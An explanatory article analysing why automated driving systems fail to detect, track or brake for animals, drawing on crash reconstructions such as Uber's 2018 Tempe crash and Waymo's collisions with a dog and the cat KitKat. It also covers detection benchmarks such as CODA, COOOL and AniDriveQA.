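|---|---|---|
| 0 m | Feet on the road | 30 m |
| 0.2 m | Raised verge | 35 m |
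| 0.5 m | Legs hidden by grass | 47 m |
| 0.7 m | Jump | 60 m |
| 1 m | High jump | 105 m |

The relative error, j / (h − j), is the same at every distance. But *Analytical Modeling and Correction of Distance Error in Homography-Based Ground-Plane Mapping* (2026) shows that when a camera's image is mapped onto the road plane, distance errors caused by calibration grow roughly with the square of the distance. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a camera 1.4 metres above the road, a one-pixel error shifts the distance reading by 0.3 metres at 30 metres and by 1.7 metres at 69 metres.

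A jump also distorts the estimated speed. Suppose a car travels at 90 km/h towards a kangaroo hopping across the road, so the real closing speed is 25 metres per second throughout. The kangaroo takes off 39 metres from the car and reaches the top of its jump about 0.38 seconds later, when its feet are 0.7 metres off the ground and the car is 30 metres away. During the rise, the estimated distance goes from 39 to 60 metres, as if the kangaroo were retreating at 54 metres per second. During the fall, it drops from 60 to 21 metres, as if the kangaroo were approaching at 104 metres per second.

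Emergency braking depends on the time left before impact. In Volvo's simulation with a pedestrian, its system began to brake 1.4 seconds before the collision. At 90 km/h, a car would be 35 metres away at that point, and braking hard would reduce the impact speed to about 42 km/h. Software that relied on each camera reading would not brake until the kangaroo was coming down from a hop, 24 metres ahead, and the car would hit it at about 61 km/h.

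This can't be the whole explanation for Volvo's trouble, because its cars also had radar, which measures distance directly. The software may have had to match each animal in the camera image with a radar echo. If the camera placed a kangaroo at 60 metres and the radar placed it at 30, the software might have treated the two readings as separate objects and confirmed neither. The kangaroo's echo may also have been weak. Pickett's published remarks don't establish whether either of these happened.

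### Distance from learned networks

Many newer systems estimate distance with a neural network instead of a formula, but the network can learn the same shortcut. *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (2019) tested a network called MonoDepth on artificial images in which the researchers changed an object's position and size separately. MonoDepth still estimated distance fairly well when only the object's vertical position changed, but its estimate stayed the same when only the size changed and the object touched the ground at the same point. The network had apparently learned to rely on the ground being flat.

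*CHARM3R* (2025) notes that some recent methods for locating objects in three dimensions from one camera still use this assumption, and that large driving datasets mostly show flat ground. Its model and the one it was built on both perform badly beyond 30 metres, but a car needs 45 metres to brake from 90 km/h.

Software could instead estimate distance from an animal's apparent size, but this requires a figure for its real size. If the software assumes that a deer is 1 metre tall at the shoulder, it will estimate that a 0.7-metre young deer 30 metres away is 43 metres away. Stereo cameras and lidar avoid both assumptions, as did the depth sensor used with the Australian kangaroo detector.

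### Waiting for confirmation

Trackers add a delay of their own. To avoid braking for a flash of light, a tracker may require several consistent detections before it passes an object on to the planner. Suppose that it needs five in a row and receives ten frames a second. A detector that never misses meets the requirement in half a second. If each frame independently has a probability p of a detection, the average number of frames needed is

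(1 − p⁵) / ((1 − p) × p⁵)

For p = 0.9, the average wait is about 7 frames, or 17 metres of travel at 90 km/h. For p = 0.6, it is about 30 frames, or 74 metres. A detector that finds the animal in most frames may still leave the car too little room to stop. Requiring three detections out of five would shorten the wait but let more false alarms through. Because real misses come in runs, the wait varies more from one animal to the next than these averages suggest.

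A tracker also has to match detections of the same object, and it usually links a new detection to an existing track only if the two are close together. If a kangaroo's apparent distance jumps by 20 metres, the tracker may start a new track and begin counting again. Animals can also move out of view. KitKat, a San Francisco cat, went under a Waymo robotaxi before the car killed it in 2025.

### The Uber crash

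The best-documented case of an automated driving system failing after it had detected something involved a person. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had lidar, radar and cameras. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
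|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

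The car had more than enough room to stop from 72 km/h when it was 74 metres from the point of impact, 3.9 seconds before the crash. Two successive positions would have been enough to show that the woman was crossing the road, but the software discarded her tracking history every time it changed her classification. When it briefly kept classifying her as a vehicle or bicycle, it predicted that she would follow her lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

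The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. After the pause, the braking the software was permitted to use could no longer prevent the crash, so it planned only a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking down at her phone, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

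Uber's design classed objects as vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", and treated every "other" object as stationary. A tracker can measure the speed of an object it can't classify, but Uber's path prediction didn't use such measurements. A deer classed as "other" while walking towards the road would have counted as an obstacle only once it was directly in the car's path.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed. It also removed the one-second pause and allowed braking to build up four times as fast. Under the old limit, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, longer than the 1.2 seconds left before impact. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, when Uber replayed the recorded sensor data with the new version, the software classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and began to brake more than four seconds before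 the original time of impact.

The sensors had therefore recorded enough for the car to stop. However, Uber ran the replay itself. The new version also had other changes, including whatever let it classify her correctly, so the replay doesn't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the history.

### Predicting where a deer will go

Software that keeps an animal's tracking history may still use it badly. The simplest motion model predicts that an object will continue in a straight line at its current speed. This works reasonably well for a person walking across a road. Volvo simulated how its own braking system, which was switched off during Uber's tests, would have handled the Tempe crash. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations, but all 20 assumed that she walked in a straight line at constant speed.

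Deer start and turn more suddenly. Because single measurements are noisy, a tracker changes its speed estimate gradually, for example with

new estimate = old estimate + k × (measured speed − old estimate)

where k is between 0 and 1. A small k suits pedestrians, whose speed changes little from one moment to the next. Suppose that k is 0.2, the tracker updates ten times a second, and a deer standing 3 metres from the lane bolts towards it at 8 metres per second. After 0.3 seconds, the estimate is only 3.9 metres per second, and the deer has already covered 2.4 metres. A larger k would follow the deer more closely, but measurement errors would then make stationary deer appear to move, and the car would brake for them.

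Rahimpour, Fallahinia and colleagues tried to predict such movements from thermal video in *FIR-based Future Trajectory Prediction in Nighttime Autonomous Driving* (2023). The researchers, most of them at Ford, mounted a thermal camera in the grille of a pickup and drove at night through rural Michigan, collecting 26,127 images. They drew 77,291 boxes around deer. They consider deer harder to predict than pedestrians because deer make more sudden movements and don't follow paths or traffic signals. Grass also hid the deer's legs in most cases.

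The software works in three stages. A detector finds the deer, and a classifier labels each one as high or low risk from its pose, its path and its distance from the road. The software passes only the high-risk deer to a network that predicts where the box around each deer will be in later images. The network uses two seconds of earlier box positions, the movement of individual pixels within the box, a forecast of the car's own motion, and the surrounding scene, which may contain something that blocks the deer's way.

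Detection and risk classification reached an average precision of 95% on 6,000 test images. The table shows the errors in the predicted position of the box's centre as normalised values, so they can't be converted into metres.

| Prediction | Average error | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second ahead, earlier positions only | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1 second ahead, full model | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 2 seconds ahead, full model | 0.31 | 0.36 |
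| 4 seconds ahead, full model | 0.41 | 0.52 |

The first row comes from a simpler network that extrapolates from the deer's past positions. The full model's much smaller error suggests that a deer's body movements and surroundings help predict where it will go. Leaving out the pixel movement raised the final error from 0.18 to 0.42, and leaving out the car's motion raised it to 0.32.

The observation time the model needs is a bigger obstacle. At 90 km/h, the car travels 50 metres during the two seconds of observation and another 45 while braking, so the camera would have to detect the deer at least 95 metres away. At that distance, a deer 1 metre tall at the shoulder would be about 7 pixels tall in the camera's image. Predictions also become much less accurate over the two or more seconds a car needs to brake gently. The model predicts positions in the image, so the car still needs the deer's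 distance to calculate whether they will collide. Rahimpour and colleagues doubt that the usual error measures reflect how well such systems work in practice.

The risk classifier could also introduce a new kind of miss. If it labels a grazing deer as low risk, the software doesn't predict that deer's path. The software continuously reassesses the risk, so it can correct the label when the deer starts to move, but by then the vehicle has less distance left to stop.

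### When braking is the greater risk

Sometimes a car keeps its speed because its designers judged that braking would be worse. Volvo gives human reaction time as 1.2 seconds, in which a car at 90 km/h travels 30 metres. A driver who is following more closely than that and brakes no harder than the car in front will hit it.

Uber's records show that its test cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of these, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. This supports the concern, but the NTSB doesn't say how many of the 25 followed a needless stop, so it doesn't prove that false alarms were the cause.

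The choice can be written as a simple rule. Let p be the probability that the object is real and in the car's way, C the expected harm of a sudden stop, and H the harm that the stop would prevent. The car should brake if

p × H > C, or p > C / H

Suppose that the harm of braking hard, C, is 1. If the harm of hitting a moose, H, is 100, the car should brake when it is at least 1% sure that a moose is there. If H is 10 for a deer, it should brake at 10%. If the designers count only harm to people and set H at 0.5 for a cat, C / H is 2, so the car should never brake hard for a cat, even when it is certain that one is there.

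Volvo appears to have given cats and dogs low priority early on. Volvo's Magnusson told CarAdvice that detecting them was "not an issue" for safety, although he felt sorry for their owners. He also defended recognising specific kinds of object, because a car that reacted to any shape might brake for a ball or a flying plastic bag. Volvo's current manual lists dogs and cats among the animals its system can't detect.

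Even for large animals, Volvo limited the response. According to its 2015 factsheet, Large Animal Detection could reduce the car's speed by up to 15 km/h. If the driver did nothing, a car travelling at 90 km/h could still hit a perfectly detected moose at 75 km/h, with about 69% of its original kinetic energy. The same car could avoid hitting a pedestrian altogether at speeds up to 45 km/h. Volvo doesn't explain the difference, but a cautious limit makes sense for a new function that might raise false alarms at high speed.

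Tesla describes a different policy. In April 2026, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3* (2026), Elon Musk wrote that the company puts a lot of effort into not running over animals. In the release notes for that version, which Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026) reproduces, Tesla announces better handling of small animals. It used reinforcement learning, in which software practises and receives rewards for good results, with harder examples and added rewards for "proactive safety". Tesla also claims a 20% faster reaction time. Rewards like these can change how a car responds to an animal as well as whether it detects one, so Tesla probably considered the response part of the problem. But the notes include no collision figures, and six months later Musk still described grey kittens at night as a difficulty.

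The danger of a sudden stop also depends on the traffic. On an empty street at night, C is close to zero, and stopping for a possible cat does almost no harm. A car with rear-facing sensors can check whether anyone is behind it. A fixed rule against braking for small animals therefore prevents many stops that would have been safe.

### When there is nothing to track

Better ranging, tracking and prediction can only help with animals that the car has detected. The chance that it brakes in time is roughly

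P(detected in time) × P(correct response, given detection)

Suppose a detector finds 60% of animals in time, and the later software responds correctly to 80% of those. The car then brakes for 48% of animals. Perfect detection would raise this to 80%, while perfect later software would raise it only to 60%. If the detector already finds 95%, the car brakes for 76%, and improving the later software can help more, since perfecting it would add 19 percentage points and perfecting detection would add only 4.

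Singh and colleagues' detectors found at most 60% of animals in unfamiliar scenes, and tracking recovered few of the rest. Lidar could help, but mainly by detecting some of the animals that the cameras missed rather than by correcting distance estimates.

Volvo's case also involves detection. Pickett told reporters that a kangaroo has a different shape when it sits, stands or moves (The Truth About Cars, *Defiant Kangaroos Stand Firmly in Path of Soulless, Self-Driving Future*, 2017). According to the World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars*, Volvo still could not reliably detect kangaroos after 18 months of study. The distance error may simply have been the easiest part of the problem to explain. Unlike Uber's crash, the kangaroo tests left no public record of the software's moment-to-moment output.

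Developers who hold such recordings can separate the causes by replaying an encounter and correcting one stage at a time. They would first replace the detector's output with hand-drawn boxes around the animal, then replace the estimated distances with measured ones, and finally supply the animal's true path. If the car brakes in time with the hand-drawn boxes alone, the detector was at fault. If it brakes only after the distances are corrected, the detector found the animal but the ranging failed. If it still doesn't brake with every input correct, the cause is in the planner or in the rules its designers chose.

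## How well detectors find animals they were not trained on

Researchers can test two claims about missed animals without a car. If detectors miss animals because their training data has no labeled animals, a detector trained only on people and vehicles should find very few of them. If adding more classes can't close the gap, a detector trained on cows and horses should still miss many deer.

No one seems to have published a direct test of how well detectors find animals they were not trained on. For such a test, researchers would train a detector only on people and vehicles, then run it on road images in which people have labeled every animal. They would count the animals that get a box of any class with confidence above the threshold a car would use. Several experiments come close, but they either pool animals with other objects or leave them out.

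### Training on people alone

Wang, Feiszli and colleagues (2022), in *Open-World Instance Segmentation*, trained Mask R-CNN on COCO photographs in which only people were labelled. They measured how well it outlined objects from COCO's other 79 classes, ten of which are animals. The detector could propose up to 100 objects per image and didn't have to name them. They scored it by average recall, the share of objects it found, averaged over required overlaps of 50% to 95% between the predicted and true outlines.

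The detector's recall was 4.9%. The same kind of detector trained with labels for all 80 classes reached 49.2% on the same objects, so leaving out the labels reduced recall by nine-tenths. The table shows the results for longer class lists. The last two rows use LVIS, which labels over 1,200 kinds of object in COCO's photographs.

| Classes labeled in training | Tested on | Average recall | Average recall with all classes labeled |
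|---|---|---|---|
| People | COCO's other 79 classes | 4.9% | 49.2% |
| 20 COCO classes | COCO's other 60 classes | 19.9% | 49.6% |
| All 80 COCO classes | LVIS classes outside COCO | 16.5% | 36.1% |
| Over 1,100 LVIS classes outside COCO | COCO's 80 classes | 21.7% | 35.1% |

These results support both explanations. More labels help a great deal, even with objects that have no label of their own. But a detector trained on more than 1,100 classes reached only about 60% of the recall it could have had on the classes left out of its training.

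The detectors had also started from networks trained to classify ImageNet pictures, including pictures of animals. That training evidently doesn't ensure that a network will later mark unlabeled objects in a street or a kitchen.

But the 4.9% recall is an average over objects that include cups, chairs and traffic lights as well as animals. A dog has more in common with a person than a cup does, so recall for animals may have been well above that average. A pedestrian-trained detector also learns vehicles, which might help it find animals a little more often.

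Wang, Feiszli and colleagues also tested whether the background penalty is to blame. They trained a second network to predict whether neighboring pixels belong to the same object, skipping pairs where both pixels were labeled background because those pixels might belong to unlabeled objects. When they included those pairs, average recall on unlabeled classes fell by about 15 points. When they skipped them, a network trained only on people could trace the outlines of zebras and birds.

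They then grouped the pixels into regions and added the best one to three regions per image to the detector's training as extra objects. Recall for the detector trained on people rose from 4.9% to 20.9%. This recovered more than a third but less than half of the lost recall, without any new labels.

*Scalable Scene Flow from Point Clouds in the Real World* (2021) describes a model that predicts how each lidar point is moving. The researchers withheld all labels for either pedestrians or cyclists during training, then tested the model on the withheld class. It missed many of the moving points, especially on pedestrians, but almost all the points it did report as moving were correct. Ignoring the unlabeled points in training, instead of treating them as errors, improved the results only slightly. Removing that penalty may therefore not be enough, at least for lidar motion, and the model may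 need examples of how each kind of body moves.

### Unusual objects on real roads

The nearest test with driving detectors is *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a set of 1,500 road scenes from Germany, Singapore and China. It contains 5,937 labeled objects that block the car's path or are about to. More than 90% belong to classes such as dogs, strollers and traffic cones, which are not on the usual driving list. Most of the objects are cones and barriers, and the paper reports no separate score for animals.

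The tested detectors were trained on three driving datasets. SODA10M labels pedestrians, cyclists and four kinds of vehicle. BDD100K has more classes, while Waymo's dataset puts all vehicles in one class. A predicted box counted whatever class the detector gave it, so a dog labeled as a pedestrian would count as found. The table gives the results for RetinaNet, a single-stage detector.

| Training data | Average recall on its own test data | Average recall on CODA | CODA, small objects | CODA, medium objects | CODA, large objects |
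|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODA10M | 50.7% | 11.9% | 5.6% | 6.5% | 20.6% |
| BDD100K | 40.4% | 12.8% | 4.1% | 8.3% | 21.0% |
| Waymo | 47.7% | 8.4% | 1.2% | 5.6% | 14.0% |

The 12.8% was the best result of any detector in the study. At an overlap threshold of 50%, which is closer to what braking needs, RetinaNet found between 16% and 25% of the objects. But these figures include low-scoring boxes that a car would discard. The SODA10M version drew an average of 86 boxes per image, and counting only the ten highest-scoring ones reduced its average recall from 11.9% to 5.4%.

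How well detectors find an animal depends heavily on its size in the image. By COCO's convention, a small object covers an area of less than 32 by 32 pixels and a large one more than 96 by 96. The dog in the earlier example, which measures 28 by 17 pixels at 50 metres, is small, and a deer at that distance is medium. Few animals would count as large until the car was quite close.

But weak signal can't explain all of the misses. CODA also contains large objects from familiar classes, such as oddly shaped vehicles. For all six detectors trained on Waymo's data, recall was roughly two to three times as high on these as on large objects overall, most of which were unfamiliar. An object that fills more than 9,000 pixels gives a detector plenty of visual information, so the lower recall on unfamiliar objects probably comes from training.

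The failure also begins early, in the stage that proposes where objects might be. Li, Chen and colleagues tested this stage of a two-stage detector by itself. After training on SODA10M, it proposed about 1,000 boxes per image but covered only 16% of CODA's objects at a 50% overlap threshold.

CODA probably makes detectors look worse than they are. For 1,057 of the scenes, the researchers used software to find candidate objects and discarded those that an existing detector had marked as a common class, which left the objects the detector had missed. If it had labeled a dog as a pedestrian, the dog would probably have been discarded. RetinaNet trained on BDD100K scored 10.2% on these scenes, below its 12.8% overall.

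Open-world training brought little improvement. ORE, a detector designed to report unknown objects, reached 8.3% on CODA, compared with 6.8% for an ordinary detector of similar design. The gain was this small even though ORE had used CODA to estimate the boundary between known and unknown objects.

The software that found the candidates did better. It groups lidar points into clusters, then uses the camera image to remove buildings, vegetation and common road users. Li, Chen and colleagues tested it on 309 German scenes that they had chosen without its help. At 50% overlap, it found 45% of large objects and 24% of medium ones. Faster R-CNN, a camera detector, found 8% and 7%. This is some of the best evidence that lidar can reveal objects outside the class list. But the software first removes points near the ground, and the German scenes contained no small objects, so we can tell little from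 this test about how well it would detect a cat.

### A cow, a horse or nothing

COCO has ten animal classes but none for deer. When an image contains a deer, a COCO-trained detector may draw no box, or it may draw one and label the deer a cow, which is much better for braking.

A detector that was not trained on deer can also miss one by splitting its confidence among the animals it was trained on. For example, it might score a region containing a deer as cow (0.40), horse (0.25), dog (0.15) and background (0.20). No animal class passes a threshold of 0.5, so the software discards the box, even though the animal scores add up to 0.80. Adding up these scores before applying the threshold would keep the box without any retraining.

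The closest measurement is the test with 20 labeled classes, which include birds, cats, cows, dogs, horses and sheep. The detector also had to find 60 unlabeled classes, including elephants, bears, zebras and giraffes. Its recall on those 60 was 19.9%, but that figure combines the animals with other classes such as kitchen objects and sports equipment. A detector trained on horses may well find most zebras, but we can't tell from the combined figure.

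COCO includes only three of the eight species that Singh and colleagues wanted to detect in Alberta: bears, cows and horses. ImageNet has pictures of many of the others, but its labels don't mark where the animal is in the picture. The study's scores for moose and elk therefore come only from detectors trained on both species.

Researchers could still run the missing test on the study's images, without collecting new data. They could run an unmodified COCO detector on the deer, elk, moose, bison and coyotes, and record the highest-scoring box over each animal. They could then count how many animals had no box, how many were labelled as another animal, and how many were labelled as something else, such as "person" or "bench".

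### COOOL

*COOOL* (AlShami, Kalita and colleagues, 2024), short for Challenge of Out-of-Label, is a benchmark for hazards that driving datasets leave out. It contains 200 dashcam videos from different parts of the world. The hazards include animals such as kangaroos and wild boars, objects such as plastic bags and smoke, and ordinary cars and pedestrians. University and high-school students drew a box around each object in every frame and marked the moment when the driver reacted.

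The videos contain over 100,000 vehicle boxes and about 40,000 animal boxes. An animal gets a new box in each frame, so the videos show far fewer than 40,000 animals. If they run at 30 frames per second and a typical animal stays in view for five seconds, they show fewer than 300. Most frames have one to five potential hazards. More than 10,000 boxes of all kinds are smaller than 50 by 50 pixels.

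COOOL's competition had three tasks:

- decide, for each frame, whether the driver has reacted yet
- pick out the objects that are hazards
- name the hazards

Entrants received the videos and all the boxes, but not the answers. They didn't have to find the animals, so the competition tested the steps after detection.

The score for the first task is the share of frames with the right answer. For the second, it is the number of correct guesses divided by the number of hazards or the number of guesses, whichever is larger. If a frame has two hazards and an entrant picks four objects, including both hazards, the score is 50%. The third task uses the same rule but checks whether the hazard's label appears in the entrant's description. The overall score is the average of the three.

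AlShami and colleagues supplied a simple baseline. It takes a slowdown in the boxes' movement as the sign that the driver has reacted, picks the box nearest the center of the image as the hazard, and uses captioning software to describe it. The table compares the baseline with the second-place entry, described in *Zero-shot hazard identification in Autonomous Driving* (Picek, Čermák and Hanzl, 2024), on the part of the test that decided the final ranking.

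| Task | Baseline | Second-placed entry |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's reaction | 58% | 82% |
| Picking out hazards | 22% | 57% |
| Naming hazards | 1% | 16% |
| Overall | 27% | 52% |

The winning team, out of 32, scored 57% overall, and the tenth-placed team scored 30%. The baseline scored 58% for the driver's reaction, lower than the 69% it would have scored by always answering that the driver had already reacted.

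Picek and colleagues identified hazards mainly by elimination. They labeled every object from a list of 100 everyday categories and treated anything that didn't look like a vehicle as a hazard. Many labels were absurd. Small vehicles at night were labeled "cloud" or "tank", and about 4% of the labels were "shark" or "seal". With a longer list of 1,000 categories, the software labeled pedestrians "bulletproof vests". Software that has to choose from a fixed list can pick a very wrong label, but a wrong label did little harm here as long as it wasn't a vehicle's.

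For naming, they asked MOLMO, a vision-language model, for the five most likely labels and told it to expect "unusual hazards such as various animals on the road". Even with this hint and a box around the object, it scored only 16%. Some accurate descriptions may have been marked wrong because they didn't contain the expected label. The gap between 57% and 16% fits the view that a car can more easily recognize that something is a hazard than identify it, though neither score is for animals alone.

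One change that raised the hazard score from 53.5% to 57% would be dangerous in a car. It dropped any object whose path across the image was shorter than the object's own width or height. An animal on a collision course stays in almost the same direction from the car, so it grows in the image but hardly moves across it. The filter could therefore remove the animals the car is about to hit.

#### The 2025 follow-up

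*2COOOL* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025) announced a second competition with about 700 videos, drawn from COOOL and two other dashcam collections. Entrants estimate the time until the hazard or accident, classify the clip as a hazard, an accident or neither, and identify the type of hazard. They also report who was involved, including the number of animals, and how severe any crash was. A vision-language model then turns these answers into a short written report, for example about a deer darting across the road and forcing the driver to brake.

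Every video in the first competition contained at least one hazard, but the new competition includes clips in which nothing happens, so it can penalize false alarms. Estimating the time to a hazard is also closer to what a car must do. However, the final ranking depends on written reports, which human judges assess for accuracy and clarity. A system could write an excellent report after watching a whole clip, even if it detected a deer too late for the car to brake.

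### AniDriveQA

Wang and colleagues count 12,820 images with animals in their dataset, AniDriveQA, and fewer than 500 in CODA-LM, a question-and-answer version of CODA. The animals in AniDriveQA include dogs, deer, moose, elephants and alligators.

Researchers downloaded 236 videos from Bilibili and YouTube and extracted 77,119 frames. They used two detectors, YOLOv5x and the open-vocabulary Grounding DINO, to search the frames for animals. Other models checked that each frame showed a road and matched its description, and people reviewed the remaining frames. About one in six of the extracted frames was kept.

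The questions ask for a description of the scene, the animal's species and behavior, its likely effect on the car, and a driving suggestion. Qwen-VL 72B, a large vision-language model, wrote the answers. A large model checked them against a list of possible errors, and people reviewed its corrections. Wang and colleagues used half of the images for testing.

They tested eight smaller open models without further training, then trained one of them, LLaVA-1.5-7B, on the other half. In the table, the species and behavior columns show the share of correct answers, and the other columns show scores out of 100 assigned by a language model.

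| Model | Species | Behavior | Scene description | Effect on the car | Driving suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64% | 77% | 70 | 64 | 64 |
| MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5 | 59% | 67% | 59 | 67 | 66 |
| InternLM-XComposer2.5-7B | 59% | 87% | 60 | 72 | 70 |
| Ovis-Clip-Qwen1.5-14B | 57% | 65% | 65 | 59 | 62 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55% | 24% | 54 | 55 | 58 |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-13B | 51% | 8% | 46 | 50 | 51 |
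| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 48% | 18% | 55 | 53 | 56 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47% | 12% | 52 | 50 | 52 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B after training | 74% | 87% | 73 | 71 | 68 |

The best model not trained on AniDriveQA got the species wrong in more than a third of the images, although every image contained an animal. Training on AniDriveQA raised LLaVA's species score from 47% to 74%, which is more evidence that training on labeled animals helps. Wang and colleagues don't say whether frames from the same video could end up in both the training and test halves. If they could, part of the gain may come from familiar scenes, as in the experiments by Singh and colleagues.

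The behavior score's rise from 12% to 87% probably has less to do with animals. When Wang and colleagues instead trained LLaVA on CODA-LM, which has few animals, the behavior score still rose to 77%, while the species score fell to 42%. LLaVA may have learned mostly the expected form of the answers. A test with the images blanked out would show how well it can score from the questions alone.

The judge's scores are less reliable. Wang and colleagues report a cosine similarity above 0.93 between these scores and two people's ratings, but this measure is high for almost any two lists of positive numbers of similar size. The correlation, which measures whether both raters prefer the same answers, was only 0.13 to 0.43, compared with 0.39 to 0.60 between the two people. LLaVA-1.5-7B's driving suggestions also score 52 in one comparison and 61 in another, a difference half as large as the full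 range across the eight models.

#### From answers to braking

AniDriveQA excludes frames in which the two detectors found no animal. This hides missed detections, and the animals that are hardest to detect are likely to be missing. Uploaded videos also overrepresent easy cases, as with the dashcam clips that Gupta and colleagues used.

A benchmark made from encounters posted online can greatly overstate the share of animals a detector finds. Suppose cars meet 1,000 animals, of which 400 are clearly visible and 600 are small, dark or partly hidden. A detector that finds 85% of the clear ones and 30% of the others finds 520 animals, or 52%. If only the clear encounters end up online, the detector would score 85% on a benchmark made from them.

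Answering a question about a picture also differs from detection. A question about species implies that there is an animal to look for. The answer doesn't include a distance, a speed or a precise position, and response time doesn't affect the score. A model that correctly advises slowing down for a horse 10 metres ahead gets full credit, though a car travelling at 90 km/h would hit the horse in less than half a second.

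### Colour, pose, motion and light

Of these conditions, the experiments give a useful breakdown only for size, and CODA's figures combine animals with cones and barriers. About 9% of CODA's scenes are at night, but they have no separate score. None of the experiments compares dark animals with pale ones, or animals facing the car with animals seen from the side.

A few results suggest that light and colour affect detection. Picek and colleagues found that measuring how the whole image shifts from frame to frame was less reliable at night, because subtle movements were hard to detect. Wang, Feiszli and colleagues replaced colour photographs with estimated depth maps, which raised recall from 4.9% to 10.9% for the detector trained only on people. With 20 labeled classes, the same change slightly reduced recall. Colour and texture may therefore mislead a detector most when it has been trained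 on very few kinds of object.

COOOL's labels would support a much better test because they mark every animal in every frame. Researchers could run an ordinary detector on the videos without giving it the supplied boxes, and record when it first detects each animal and how large the animal is at that point. They could sort the results by species, coat colour, pose and time of day. They could also count how often the detector first detects an animal after the driver has already reacted.

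## What collisions between automated vehicles and animals show about the cause

A collision shows how the whole system, from sensors to brakes, performed on a real road, but the public record of these collisions contains little detail. Companies report crashes to NHTSA and write the descriptions themselves. A typical report gives one speed and a few sentences about what the animal did, without sensor recordings or software logs. Publication of a report doesn't mean that NHTSA has examined the cause. For a few collisions, there are also videos, witness accounts or company statements, which sometimes rule out one or more of the five ways to miss an animal.

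### The dog on Toland Street

On the morning of 21 May 2023, a Waymo car travelling at 37 km/h killed a small dog on Toland Street in San Francisco. The car was driving itself, with a test driver in the driver's seat. In NHTSA's *Report 30270-5762* (2023), Waymo wrote that the dog ran into the street in front of the car, but did not mention detection or braking.

According to Futurism, Waymo later said that its software had identified the dog but could not avoid it because it was running so fast. The test driver had not seen the dog. Popular Science still counts the collision among the cases in which a car failed to spot an animal fast enough.

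Both accounts can be true, because Waymo didn't say how far away the dog was when the software identified it. With a delay of half a second and hard braking, a car needs about 13 metres to stop from 37 km/h. If the software identified the dog 20 metres ahead, the car had room to stop, so the fault lay in the prediction or the response. If it identified the dog 5 metres ahead, braking came too late, either because the dog had only just appeared or because the detector had missed it until then.

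Waymo's statement, if accurate, rules out a complete failure of the sensors or the detector, and darkness can't have been a factor at 10:56 a.m. CarExpert quotes the company as saying its investigation was ongoing. Neither Waymo nor any official body appears to have published a final finding on the cause.

### KitKat

A security camera filmed the next well-known case. Shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025, a driverless Waymo stopped to pick up passengers outside Randa's Market, a shop on 16th Street in San Francisco. As the car pulled away, it ran over KitKat, a cat that lived at the shop.

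Three days later, Waymo said that a cat had "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". Two witnesses told the local news site Mission Local (2025) that KitKat had sat in front of the car for five to eight seconds before going under it. The video, which the shop's owner released in December, shows KitKat under the car, near the front right tyre, for about 25 seconds. A woman crouched there and tried to get the cat out, then stepped back, and the car drove off within seconds.

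Waymo's description in NHTSA's *Report 30270-12070* (2025), filed in November, is closer to the video than to its first statement. Waymo wrote that the cat sat partly under the front right corner, then moved further under the car when a pedestrian seemed to reach for it. The rear right tyre hit the cat at 8 km/h. That last movement may be what Waymo meant by "darted", but the first statement left out everything before it. Katherine Barna, a Waymo spokeswoman, said in The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025) that Waymo hadn't mentioned the woman because it did not want to suggest she was to blame.

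The crash report lists no investigating agency, so there is no official account of what the software detected.

#### The blind area

A car's body hides the ground close to it from its own sensors. Suppose a roof sensor is at height H and at distance b behind the front edge of the bonnet, which is at height e. An animal of height c disappears from the sensor's view when its distance from that edge is less than

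x = b × (e − c) / (H − e)

A car's body can hide a cat 0.25 metres tall from a sensor when the cat is within about 0.9 metres of the car, assuming the sensor is 2 metres high and 2 metres behind the car's edge, and the edge is 0.8 metres high. Sensors mounted low on the bumpers and corners can cover this strip. Barna told The New York Times that Waymo designs its cars to have no blind spots around them, but she confirmed that they have no sensors underneath and no view of the road below.

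KitKat moved from an area the car's sensors could cover to the space under the car, which they could not. Missy Cummings, who heads George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, told Mission Local that Waymo's cars lack "object permanence", the understanding that something still exists when it is out of sight. A human driver who saw the cat go under the car would know it was still there.

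Cummings also said that automated vehicles have no memory, which is too strong, because a tracker keeps an object for a short time after the last detection. The tracker in the earlier example lost a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, which is less than a second at ten frames per second. According to the video, KitKat was under the car for about 25 seconds, or 250 frames at that rate, although part of the cat may have been visible in some of them.

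On an open road, it makes sense to drop an object quickly, since a detection that doesn't return was probably false. Under a parked car, the opposite is true. If sensors cover the whole edge of the car, an animal can't leave unseen, so the software could keep a count:

animals underneath = animals that went under − animals that came out

The car would wait while the count was above zero, but the count is only as reliable as the detector. If the detector misses one in ten cats going under the car and one in ten coming out, the car would sometimes fail to wait for a cat and sometimes keep waiting after one had left. When it kept waiting, it would need another way to check, such as asking a remote operator. Sensors under the car would make the count unnecessary, and both the shop's owner and the woman in the video suggested them.

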